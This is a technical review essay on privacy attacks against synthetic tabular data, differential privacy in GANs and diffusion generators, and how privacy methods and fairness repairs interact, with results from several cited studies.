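A hospital or bank may publish generated records because it cannot share the originals. The published table can still expose a real person, even though none of its rows describes one. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) show this in *The DCR Delusion* using the Adult census data, where exactly one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. They trained many CTGANs on data that included this person's record and many on data that did not. Somebody from the Netherlands appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets generated with the record in the training data, and in none of those generated without it. Anyone who finds that value in the published table therefore knows that this person's record was in the training data.

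Knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals very little if the data came from a census, but it would reveal their diagnosis if the data came from an HIV clinic.

### Membership and attribute inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether someone's record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a person's record and tries to fill in a missing value, such as race or length of hospital stay. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, measured how well synthetic tables protect people against both attacks.

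They treat membership inference as a game. A coin toss decides whether the target's record goes into the training data, and the attacker has to guess the result from the published table. The attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = P(\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{in}) - P(\text{guess "in"} \mid \text{out}),$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. With the original table, the attacker can simply look the person up, so the advantage is 1. The privacy gain from publishing synthetic data instead is 1 − Adv.

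The attacker does not need to spot a telltale value by eye, because a classifier can learn what difference the target makes:

1. Obtain other records from the same population.
2. Train several generators on samples of these records, then train them again with the target's record added.
3. Generate datasets from all of them and summarise each one, for example by its averages, value counts or correlations.
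4. Train a classifier to tell from the summary whether the target was included.
5. Apply the classifier to the published dataset.

The practice generators in step 2 are called shadow models. The attack assumes a well-equipped attacker who has similar data and knows which kind of generator the publisher used.

Stadler and colleagues ran privacy attacks against ten people in each of two datasets, Adult and a file of Texas hospital discharges. Five were chosen at random and five were outliers, with rare categories or extreme values. Synthetic data protected the randomly chosen people almost perfectly but often failed to protect the outliers. When CTGAN generated the hospital data, three of the five outliers had a privacy gain below 0.3 against one version of the attack. For one patient the gain was below 0.005, so publishing the synthetic table was hardly safer for that patient than publishing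 the real one. Each training set had only 1,000 records, and a single person's record would probably affect the synthetic data less in a larger training set.

Averages over everyone hide this problem, which is also one of fairness. Stadler and colleagues picked their outliers to represent minorities in the population. A publisher who reports good average protection may be giving very little to the people who differ most from the majority.

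Older anonymisation methods can also leave some people exposed. Stadler and colleagues compared synthetic data with a procedure from the English health service that groups categories, caps extreme values and deletes rows with rare values. The procedure protected the patients whose rows it deleted but left others exposed. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network, a model that describes each column in terms of a few others, protected those exposed patients better but another patient less well. Models that predicted a patient's risk of dying were 72.2% accurate with the real data, 70.5% with the older procedure and 68.0% with the synthetic data. Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods, and that their effects are harder to predict.

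A more recent comparison, *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), found that modern synthetic data generators can combine privacy and realism better than methods that add noise to real records. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, which compared synthetic data with deleting and grouping values, not with adding noise. Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, a company whose generator was among those tested.

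### Newer attacks

Diffusion models produce more realistic tables than older generators, but they also leak information about their training records. A public contest in 2025 invited people to attack three of these models, each trained on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, report that 71 participants made over 700 submissions. The organisers scored each attack by the share of training records it identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others, so random guessing would score 10%.

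| What the attacker had | Best score, single table | Best score, linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and the model itself | 46% | 35% |

Half the records in the contest came from the training data, so at a score of 25%, about 71% of the flagged records had actually been in it, and at 46%, about 82% had. A publisher is better off releasing only the table and keeping the model private, but even the table alone exposed some people.

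Most entrants attacked TabDDPM. The few who also attacked TabSyn, which runs the diffusion process on a compressed representation of the data, had less success with it. *FERMI* (2026) likewise found TabDDPM the most vulnerable of the models it attacked, on all three datasets. The contest included no GANs, so its results don't show whether diffusion models leak more than GANs do.

### Why distance is a poor measure of privacy

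Shadow-model attacks can require hundreds of trained generators, so many publishers use a test that needs less computation. They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record, then do the same for a holdout set of real records that weren't used to train the generator. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the holdout records are. The comparison usually uses the 5th percentile of each set of distances.

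This test can catch a generator that copies its training data, but Yao and colleagues show that it misses many other privacy leaks. They generated more than 10,000 datasets with three older generators, including CTGAN, and nearly all of them passed. But for one of these generators on Adult, an attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the 1,000 people in the training data, and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. All the datasets from two diffusion models also passed, but an attacker with access to one of those models, TabDDPM, could identify over 20% of its training records with no false alarms.

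The distance between a synthetic record and a real one is a poor measure of privacy risk because it gives all columns similar weight, whereas the risk depends on how much a particular value reveals about a particular person. Adult, for example, has 15 columns and only one person from the Netherlands. A synthetic record that matches this person in every column except native country is very close to the real one but reveals nothing, since many Americans have similar records. A record that matches only in native country is about as distant as possible, yet it identifies the person.

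Deleting synthetic records that exactly match real ones can reduce privacy. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) points out that if a publisher generates enough data, a common combination of values should turn up by chance. If it never does, an attacker can infer that the publisher filtered it out because a real person has it.

Scassola and colleagues offer a compromise between the distance test and a full attack. They train the same generator on two datasets that share some records and differ in the rest, then train a classifier to distinguish the two resulting synthetic datasets. If the classifier can also identify which training set a real record came from, the synthetic data must contain information specific to the training data. The test requires training only two generators and, by their account, is about as sensitive as the best attacks.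 It is less realistic, because nobody normally publishes two such synthetic datasets.

Any test based on an attack has the same weakness as the tests for edited photographs, because a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. Van Breugel and van der Schaar add that data that seem private today may not stay private as attackers improve and obtain more data. A published table cannot be recalled, so a publisher would like a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

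### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as training a generator and drawing records from it. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set A of possible outputs. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

$$P[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in A].$$

Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on anyone's record, which makes it useless. Larger values let each record influence the output more, so they protect people less.

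ε limits what an attacker can learn from the output. If the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the training data contains the target's record or somebody else's in its place, then seeing the output can make them at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain of either answer. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. For ε = 10 it is 99.995%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection, although the noise may still defeat the attacks people use in practice. Many methods satisfy a slightly weaker form with a second parameter, δ, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability such as one in 100,000.

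Differential privacy also has a post-processing property, which means that nothing anyone calculates from a private output alone can weaken the guarantee. A user can train any number of models on a private synthetic dataset, or apply any of the fairness repairs above, without further exposing the people in the original data. The property no longer applies if the user goes back to the real records, for instance to tune the repair.

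### Two ways to make a GAN private

A GAN's generator learns about the real data only through the discriminator, so a designer has to protect only the discriminator. If the discriminator is differentially private, the post-processing property extends the guarantee to the generator and everything it produces.

One way to protect the records is to add noise to the discriminator's gradients. In ordinary training, each real record in a batch contributes a gradient, which is used to adjust the discriminator. The private version shortens any gradient above a fixed length to limit each record's effect, then sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total. Each step uses up part of the privacy budget ε, and training stops when none is left. DP-WGAN applies this method to a Wasserstein GAN.

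PATE-GAN instead divides the real records among many discriminators, called teachers:

1. Split the training data into separate parts and train one teacher on each.
2. Have the teachers vote on whether each generated record looks real.
3. Add Laplace noise to the vote counts and take the majority.
4. Train another discriminator, the student, on the generated records with these noisy answers as labels.
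5. Train the generator to fool the student.

Each person's record goes to a single teacher, so it can change only one vote, and the noise is large enough to hide that vote. The student never receives a real record.

The privacy proof covers the algorithm, but the software may not implement it correctly. Stadler and colleagues attacked the published code for PATE-GAN and for PrivBayes, a private Bayesian network, with ε = 0.1. Some outliers in the hospital data had privacy gains below 0.1, although the theory guaranteed at least 0.89. Both programs had read the range of each numerical column and the list of categories directly from the real data without adding noise, so a patient with the highest bill or a unique category visibly affected the output.

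Stadler and colleagues fixed this by taking the ranges and categories from other sources, and the guarantee then held again for most outliers. But the new ranges fitted the data badly. Average accommodation charges were between about 9,000 and 11,000 dollars in the real samples, but more than 200,000 in synthetic data from the Bayesian network, even without privacy noise. A publisher whose data are unique may have no good outside source for these ranges.

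### Private data can still carry the sensitive pattern

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from that person's own record. Sensitive patterns are facts about groups, which differential privacy deliberately leaves intact because the data would otherwise have no statistical use.

Suppose a company hired 80% of its 5,000 male applicants and 40% of its 5,000 female applicants. Replacing one woman's record with another's changes the women's hiring rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, so hiding any individual requires very little noise. If the company publishes the numbers of hired and rejected men and women with Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published hiring gap will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of the original 40-point gap. Every applicant has a strong privacy guarantee, but a model trained on these figures can still learn the bias almost perfectly.

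An attacker can also use the pattern to guess private facts about people who were never in the data. In Stadler and colleagues' attribute inference test, publishing synthetic data barely reduced an attacker's advantage in guessing a patient's race. For one patient they examined, the advantage was already small with the real data, because the attacker relied on how race relates to other columns in the whole population, and including the patient's record made little difference. Even a differentially private generator at ε = 0.1 did not guarantee much improvement, and this kind of guess is not a leak under differential privacy.

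At very small values of ε, the noise can weaken the pattern, but it usually destroys useful relationships in the process.

### The same noise costs small groups more

The noise needed to hide one person in a count does not depend on the size of that person's group, because adding or removing someone changes the count by at most 1. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough to publish the count with ε-differential privacy. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1.

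| Group size | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The error relative to group size is a hundred times larger for the small group, and larger still in a detailed table. If the 50 people are spread evenly over ten occupations, each cell contains five people, and the typical error per cell at ε = 1 is 28%.

Noise can also change the size of groups, and whether they grow or shrink depends on the method. The noisy count for an empty cell is negative half the time. PrivBayes replaces negative counts with zero but keeps positive ones, so at ε = 1 an empty cell ends up with an average count of 0.5, and 1,000 empty cells add about 500 people who do not exist. This makes rare combinations look more common.

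Voting in PATE-GAN has the opposite tendency. Suppose there are 100 teachers and a group has 50 members. At most 50 teachers have trained on a record from this group, so a synthetic record resembling the group can win a majority only if some of the other teachers also vote "real". If those teachers all vote "fake", the generator learns not to produce such records.

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, observed both tendencies when they compared PrivBayes, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN over a range of privacy levels. PrivBayes made groups more equal in size as privacy became stricter (a Robin Hood effect). PATE-GAN usually enlarged the majority at the expense of the minority (a Matthew effect). DP-WGAN roughly preserved the shares of men and women when ε was above 0.1. At smaller values, training ended after a few steps and the shares looked random.

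PATE-GAN could lose a small group entirely. When Ganev and colleagues reduced women's share of the Adult dataset to less than 10%, PATE-GAN generated almost no women at nearly every privacy level. When they cut the number of eights in a set of handwritten digits to a tenth, it produced no eights, even without privacy noise. Part of the problem therefore comes from PATE-GAN's design or training rather than from the privacy noise.

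Models trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy for the minority than for the majority, whether the generator had enlarged the minority or shrunk it. The extra records PrivBayes generated for small groups came mostly from noise, so models could learn little from them.

For anyone trying to remove a sensitive pattern, the most worrying result is that a privacy method can create one in data that had none. Ganev and colleagues selected records from Adult and the hospital data so that sex and outcome were statistically independent. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's output for both datasets nevertheless contained a link between the two, the kind of pattern FairGAN was designed to remove.

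### Does privacy make models less fair?

Strict privacy reliably makes models less accurate, but its effect on fairness varies. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data*, compared PrivBayes with two private versions of CTGAN, one based on noisy gradients and the other on teachers. They trained logistic regression models on the output and tested them on real people. One of their datasets was COMPAS, where a positive prediction means that the model expects a defendant to reoffend. They also made a fairer version of it with Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method. The table gives the percentage of positive predictions for each group:

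| Training data | Adult: women / men | COMPAS: Black / white | Relabelled COMPAS: Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6 / 22 | 50 / 30 | 49 / 46 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 6 / 20 | 61 / 40 | 59 / 30 |
| CTGAN with teachers, ε = 10 | 19 / 32 | 51 / 28 | 48 / 53 |
| CTGAN with teachers, ε = 0.1 | 24 / 23 | 44 / 47 | 45 / 47 |
| CTGAN with noisy gradients, ε = 10 | 25 / 23 | 49 / 27 | 46 / 57 |

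On the original data, most of the generators with weak privacy preserved the gap between groups. The apparent exception, CTGAN with noisy gradients on Adult, produced a model that did worse than guessing. It correctly identified only about a fifth of high earners while giving a positive prediction to about a quarter of everyone. The near-parity at ε = 0.1 also coincided with a loss of accuracy.

Relabelling had reduced the gap in COMPAS from 20 points to 3, but the last column shows that the gap grew to 29 points after PrivBayes generated a private version of the repaired data. CTGAN with noisy gradients produced a gap of 11 points in the opposite direction. Making repaired data private may therefore undo the repair, so a publisher needs to test the final dataset.

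The result of that test depends on which records the publisher uses. Pereira and colleagues also tested the models on synthetic records, as a recipient without access to the real data would have to. The models generally looked fairer on synthetic records than on real ones, except on Adult at ε = 0.1. Testing on synthetic records could also overstate accuracy. For CTGAN with noisy gradients on COMPAS at ε = 10, the AUROC of the logistic regression was 0.32 lower on real records than on synthetic ones. Models trained on PrivBayes data, however, ranked real records more accurately than synthetic ones.

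This agrees with Xu and Zhang's earlier comparison, but privacy complicates the usual solution of testing on real records. The publisher can run the test and share the result, but sharing a figure calculated from those records reveals information about the people in them. Strictly, the figure needs noise too, which makes it least reliable for the smallest groups.

### A misleading winner on student data

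Synthetic data can do well on a single privacy or fairness score simply because they are bad data. Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, compared five generators on three sets of student records and concluded that DECAF, the causal GAN, balanced privacy and fairness best. But DECAF has no privacy mechanism, and half of the privacy score measured how far the synthetic data's distribution was from that of the real data, so a poor imitation scored well. The other half combined the results of a membership attack with a count of how many people share the same characteristics.

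Models trained on DECAF's data also predicted poorly:

| Training data | AUROC, school mathematics | AUROC, Open University | AUROC, law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| CTGAN | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 1 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DECAF | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

On two of the three datasets, DECAF's models predicted no better than chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DECAF was the least useful overall, but its poor predictions probably also explain part of its apparent success on the other two measures.

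Ordinary fairness repairs also improved fairness more on the synthetic data than on the real data. On the law school records, reweighing raised the average fairness score by 21.5% for CTGAN's data (from 0.75 to about 0.91) and by only 5.7% for the real data (from 0.87 to about 0.92). The repair to CTGAN's data therefore mostly made up for unfairness that CTGAN had added.

### Repairing fairness after adding privacy

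The post-processing property lets a user receive private data and correct unfairness later. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested when this correction works best. They used AIM, a private generator that fits a model to noisy counts, on Adult, COMPAS, newer American income data and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They applied eight fairness methods and three kinds of classifier at twelve privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to 20, repeated everything with 20 random seeds, and tested the models on real records.

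The fairness methods act at three different points:

- **Before training**, the user changes the data, for example by reweighing records.
- **During training**, the user adds a fairness constraint to the model's objective.
- **After training**, the user adjusts the model's predictions. Reject option classification, for instance, changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, while another method changes some predictions at random to equalise the groups' error rates.

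Compared with leaving the private data unrepaired, the repairs reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 0.119 on average and the risk difference by 0.088. Each shrank in roughly three quarters of the comparisons. But the gap in overall accuracy grew by 0.020, so whether repair improves fairness on average depends on which kind of fairness the user wants.

Adjusting predictions after training gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined fairness and accuracy into a single distance from an ideal model. By this measure, the best adjustment method beat the best method applied before training in 73% of comparisons and the best applied during training in 79%, though the average margins were small (0.020 and 0.029). They suggest that a model trained on noisy data may still rank people usefully, and an adjustment can work with that ranking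 directly. The other methods have to learn a correction from the noisy records. One method that converts the data into a fairer representation occasionally eliminated one of the outcomes from the COMPAS data, so no model could be trained.

These results may not carry over to GANs. Angelozzi and Arcolezi chose generators based on counts because these had been more useful than private GANs for tables in earlier comparisons. With MST, a simpler generator of the same kind, the repairs still narrowed the gaps. But even at weak privacy levels, accuracy remained well below what the same repairs achieved on real data, since no repair can restore information that the generator has lost.

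With this approach, every user has to repair their own model, which a shared fair dataset was meant to avoid. In their main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjustments on a separate set of real records, whose owners had no privacy guarantee. When they used private records instead, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Fairness needs the attribute that privacy would withhold

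The simplest way to keep people's ethnicity private is never to collect it, but then nobody can check how a model treats different ethnic groups. Liu and colleagues note this conflict for student records, where ethnicity is private but needed to assess fairness. Nearly every method for making models fairer also needs the sensitive attribute. Reject option classification even uses it when making each decision, which would count as disparate treatment in some settings.

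Other columns can act as proxies for a sensitive one, so withholding the sensitive column may mainly hinder people who want to measure discrimination. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that photographs have no column for ethnicity, so a developer who wants to measure bias must ask people to label the images or use another model to guess. Both methods create new sensitive information, possibly with errors, about people who never supplied it.

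The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so sex, the attribute that most experiments in this field use, is legally easier to process than many others. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring.

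The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not be used to correct the bias effectively. It must also restrict access and re-use, apply strong security measures such as replacing names with codes, and not pass the data to anyone else. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to move this exception into a new article and extend it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so a developer who relies on it should check the current consolidated text.

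Under the 2024 wording, a provider has to consider synthetic data before using real people's ethnicity. Pereira and colleagues found that models often looked fairer on synthetic records than on real ones, which is one argument that synthetic data are not enough. But to check whether this is true of its own system, a provider has to compare the two, which requires real people's ethnicity. A GAN also has to be trained on real people's ethnicity before it can generate records with a realistic ethnicity column.

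## What does removal cost in accuracy, and do other methods do better?

Nearly every repair described so far lowered accuracy. Some loss is unavoidable when positive labels are more common in one group than the other, because a model that satisfies demographic parity must then predict some labels incorrectly. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). The limit applies to any model, whether trained on GAN output or real records.

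### The least that parity can cost

For each group a, let p_a be the share of people with a positive label, q_a the share the model accepts and e_a the model's error rate. If the model made no mistakes, q_a would equal p_a. Each mistake changes the number of accepted people by one, so the two shares differ by at most the error rate:

$$|q_a - p_a| \le e_a.$$

The gap in the labels can therefore be split into three steps:

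$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; |p_1 - q_1| + |q_1 - q_0| + |q_0 - p_0| \;\le\; e_1 + |q_1 - q_0| + e_0.$$

Under parity, q₁ equals q₀ and the middle term is zero. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least the gap in the labels, so at least one group has an error rate of half that gap or more. If q₁ and q₀ differ, the minimum for the sum falls by the size of the difference.

In the hiring table from the first section, the employer hired 80% of the men and 40% of the women, so under parity a model's error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.4. A model that accepts three of the four hired men, both hired women and one rejected woman reaches this minimum, because it makes one mistake among the five people of each sex.

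In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than 50,000 dollars, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. A model could still reach parity by classifying every man correctly and labeling 31% of the women as high earners, including all who are. It would misclassify 19.7% of the women, and women make up a third of the data, so its overall accuracy would be about 93.6%. Ordinary classifiers reach only about 86% on Adult. They already make more errors than parity requires, so they can get closer to parity partly by making different errors instead of additional ones.

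Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows this. They trained a neural network to predict income while an adversary tried to recover sex from its last layer, and increased the adversary's weight:

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
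| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, most of the gap was gone and the network had lost less than one point of accuracy. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. Larger losses, such as the 11 points of AUROC that DECAF's strictest setting lost on Adult, therefore probably come more from the method than from the limit.

### When the labels are the wrong yardstick

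All these errors are disagreements with recorded labels, and the labels may reflect discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and half of each group are qualified. The employer hires all 50 qualified men but only 30 of the 50 qualified women. A model that accepts exactly the qualified applicants satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes, but it disagrees with the employer's records on 20 of the 100 women. Its error rates for the two groups sum to 0.2, which equals the gap between their recorded hiring rates, and all of this apparent error comes from the employer's mistakes.

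This reply does not excuse every loss of accuracy. A second model might accept the same men as the first, the 30 women who were hired and 20 unqualified women. It would also satisfy parity and disagree with the records about 20% of the women. But it would wrongly accept 20 women and wrongly reject another 20, so its real error rate among women would be 40%. Both models have the same accuracy on the recorded labels, so telling them apart requires another source of information about who was qualified.

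In the DECAF credit experiment, the researchers knew the data was biased because they had added the bias themselves, and removing it made predictions more accurate. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) also cites work in which fairness constraints improved overall performance when labels were noisy.

The reply is weaker for Adult, where the label is a person's income rather than a decision about them. Discrimination may have lowered women's pay, but the census still records what they earned. A lender deciding whether a woman can afford a loan needs her actual income, so predicting what she would have earned in a fairer labour market is an error for that purpose.

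### TabFairGAN against a diffusion model

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as the strongest generators for tables. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fair version, which later work calls FairTabDDPM. The network learns to generate a record for a requested label and protected attribute. To generate a dataset, the user draws labels at their real frequencies and protected attributes uniformly, independently of the label. Men and women in the output, for example, then have the same rate of positive labels.

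Yang and colleagues compared it with TabFairGAN, which they call FairTGAN, and with several other generators. They trained a classifier on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real records. Their main measure is the demographic parity ratio, the lowest group's rate of positive predictions divided by the highest group's:

$$\text{DPR} = \frac{\min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a)}{\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a)}.$$

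A ratio of 1 is parity, and the American 80% rule corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. In the table, the protected attribute is sex for Adult and COMPAS and age for the bank data:

| Training data | Ratio, Adult | Ratio, Bank | Ratio, COMPAS | Mean ratio | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.462 | 0.891 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion, no fairness method) | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.558 | 0.385 | 0.856 |
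| FairCB (oversampling) | 0.286 | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.560 | 0.864 |
| TabFairGAN | 0.554 | 0.338 | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.816 |
| FairTabDDPM | 0.543 | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.684 | 0.847 |

On Adult, models trained on data from TabFairGAN, a GAN, and FairTabDDPM, a diffusion model, were about equally fair. On the other two datasets, TabFairGAN's data led to less fair models than the real data did, while FairTabDDPM's led to fairer ones. FairCB, which interpolates between real records as SMOTE does, kept more accuracy than either, but its records are very close to those of real people.

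In an appendix, Yang and colleagues overwrote the protected attributes in each training set with uniform random values, so that the classifier could not learn to use them directly. With the real Adult data, the ratio barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.307, as we would expect from the shuffled hiring table. But with TabFairGAN's data, the mean ratio rose from 0.447 to 0.662 and AUROC rose slightly, to 0.820. FairTabDDPM's mean ratio fell to 0.658, leaving the diffusion model ahead only in AUROC, by 2.7 points. Much of TabFairGAN's poor result therefore came from classifiers that used the protected attribute itself, which a user can prevent by withholding the column.

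That lead takes time. FairTabDDPM needed about 20 minutes to generate a dataset as large as the training data, and TabFairGAN needed 0.3 seconds.

The comparison also lacks an obvious competitor. If FairTabDDPM worked perfectly, its output would have the distribution

$$P(y)\,U(s)\,P(x \mid y, s),$$

where U gives every group the same share. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing produces P(y) P(s) P(x | y, s) from the real records, which differs only in keeping the groups at their real sizes. In the ideal case, then, the diffusion model is an elaborate way to reweigh a dataset and equalise its groups. Yang and colleagues did not test reweighing, so their results don't show what the generator adds to fairness.

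### Parity "by construction"

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* goes further by leaving the label out of the request. An autoencoder learns to rebuild records from a limited set of codes. A diffusion model then learns to refine these rough records, given the protected attribute. Neither stage has a fairness penalty. To generate data, the user draws each value of the protected attribute with equal probability, and the paper claims that the output satisfies demographic parity "by construction".

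Drawing s evenly makes the groups equal in size but does not remove the bias, because each group's records still come from P(x, y | s), which the model learned from the biased data. In the hiring table, for example, there are equal numbers of men and women, but their outcomes are very different.

The paper's further argument is that guidance, a method of steering a diffusion model, pulls the groups together. Guidance combines the network's prediction with the protected attribute, D_s, and its prediction without it, D_∅:

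$$D = D_\varnothing + w\,(D_s - D_\varnothing).$$

The experiments use w = 1, which reduces this to D_s, so guidance has no effect. Larger weights exaggerate the differences between the groups. Only a weight below 1 would bring the groups closer, but the method uses weights of at least 1. According to the paper's limitations section, there is no theoretical guarantee.

The experiments gave a mean demographic parity ratio of 0.702, which the paper presents as a 47% improvement on FairTabDDPM. It also claims a 100% improvement in the equalized odds ratio, which is the smaller of two ratios between groups, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. But most of the fairness figures it lists for FairTabDDPM are those of TabDDPM, the model without a fairness method. By the figures that Yang and colleagues published, FairTabDDPM has a parity ratio of 0.684, slightly worse than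 0.702, and an equalized odds ratio of 0.714, better than the paper's 0.686. Neither difference means much, because the standard deviations across three runs were between 0.11 and 0.24 on the individual datasets.

Mean AUROC was 0.708, about 15 points below the best generator without a fairness method and 14 below FairTabDDPM. On COMPAS it was 0.609. As with several earlier methods, some of the measured fairness may be a by-product of poor predictions. Nothing in the method removes the link between features and group, although the paper defends the accuracy loss as a necessary result of removing it.

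### A faithful generator keeps the disparity

Better generators do not solve the problem by themselves, because an accurate copy includes the sensitive pattern. Nagesh, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memisis*, present a tool that runs existing generators and evaluates their output. They demonstrate it on records of psychiatric patients diagnosed with either schizophrenia or an affective disorder. They trained six generators on 1,000 records, drew 500 synthetic records from each, and tested models trained on the results on real data. A false positive is a wrong prediction of schizophrenia. The table shows how many times higher the false positive rate was for Black patients:

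| Training data | Accuracy | Black patients relative to white patients | Black men relative to white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 0.94 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| CTGAN | 0.81 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The diffusion model matched the original data's accuracy and kept most of the racial disparity. The GANs produced smaller ratios between racial groups but did not fix the disparity. The overall false positive rate was 7% with the original data and with the diffusion model, but between 15% and 32% with each of the other five generators. When everyone is misdiagnosed more often, the ratio between two groups can shrink even though neither group is better off.

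The ratios for small groups are rough. For Asian men, the diffusion model's ratio was 0, compared with 1.4 in the original data. Nagesh and colleagues write that Black men had a higher rate than white men with every generator, but their own figure for PATE-GAN contradicts this.

### Reweighting, constraints and thresholds

As with private data, a developer who has the real records and controls the model doesn't need a generator. They can reweigh or resample the records before training, constrain the classifier during training (for instance with an adversary like Zhao and Gordon's), or set a different decision threshold for each group afterwards. For example, to hire 60% of men and 60% of women, an employer would rank each group by the model's scores and accept the top 60% of each.

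These results on Adult come from earlier sections and from Zhao and Gordon's experiment:

| Repair | Parity gap: before | Parity gap: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled real records, decision tree | 0.165 | 0.033 | 86.05% | 84.3% |
| Constrained neural network | 0.189 | 0.032 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| FairGAN's records, linear SVM | 0.178 | 0.046 | 84.7% | 82.2% |

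The researchers used different models and cleaned the data differently, so small differences in their results mean little. Still, the two simpler repairs left smaller gaps than FairGAN and reduced accuracy less.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. The largest is by Cruz and Hardt, who trained 11,000 models on American census and medical data and measured accuracy against equality of odds. They included two methods that alter the data and three that constrain the classifier. Such methods are hard to compare, since one may look good only because it started from a better model or left a larger gap between groups. To find out how good each model's underlying scores were, Cruz and Hardt first "unprocessed" it by choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and adjusted its thresholds for each group, allowing different amounts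 of unfairness. On the census tasks, this single model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness. The two methods that altered the data did poorly.

This result was expected, because theory predicts that thresholds are close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Modern classifiers may produce such scores on large tabular datasets, and most of the datasets in the study had more than half a million records. The study did not test synthetic data or images, and it used a fairness criterion other than demographic parity.

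*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect the same result. It covers every possible decision rule, including those that use the protected attribute, and a wide range of fairness measures, including demographic parity. The best trade-offs between fairness and performance always come from rules that apply group-specific thresholds to each person's probability of success. This holds at whatever stage the developer intervenes, so a model trained on synthetic data can at best match the decisions that good thresholds would produce directly. With some fairness measures, the optimal rule prefers people with a lower probability of success, which few decision-makers would want to defend.

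Like reject option classification, separate thresholds usually raise the problem of disparate treatment. Withholding the protected attribute from a model does not necessarily prevent it from using separate thresholds. Wilms and Heitz describe a constrained classifier that applied different thresholds to the two groups without receiving the attribute.

Few studies directly compare GAN data with these repairs. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) compared TabFairGAN with reweighing, two other published repairs and their new method, on Adult and two newer census tasks. They trained five kinds of classifier on each result and repeated everything five times. TabFairGAN's results varied far more than the others', and it usually lost more accuracy than the new method. MultiFair, which interpolates between records from different groups, also did better than TabFairGAN overall.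 Reweighing worked well with boosted decision trees but less well with the other classifiers, and it can't be adjusted to make a partial correction. Constraining the classifier gave slightly better trade-offs than the new method.

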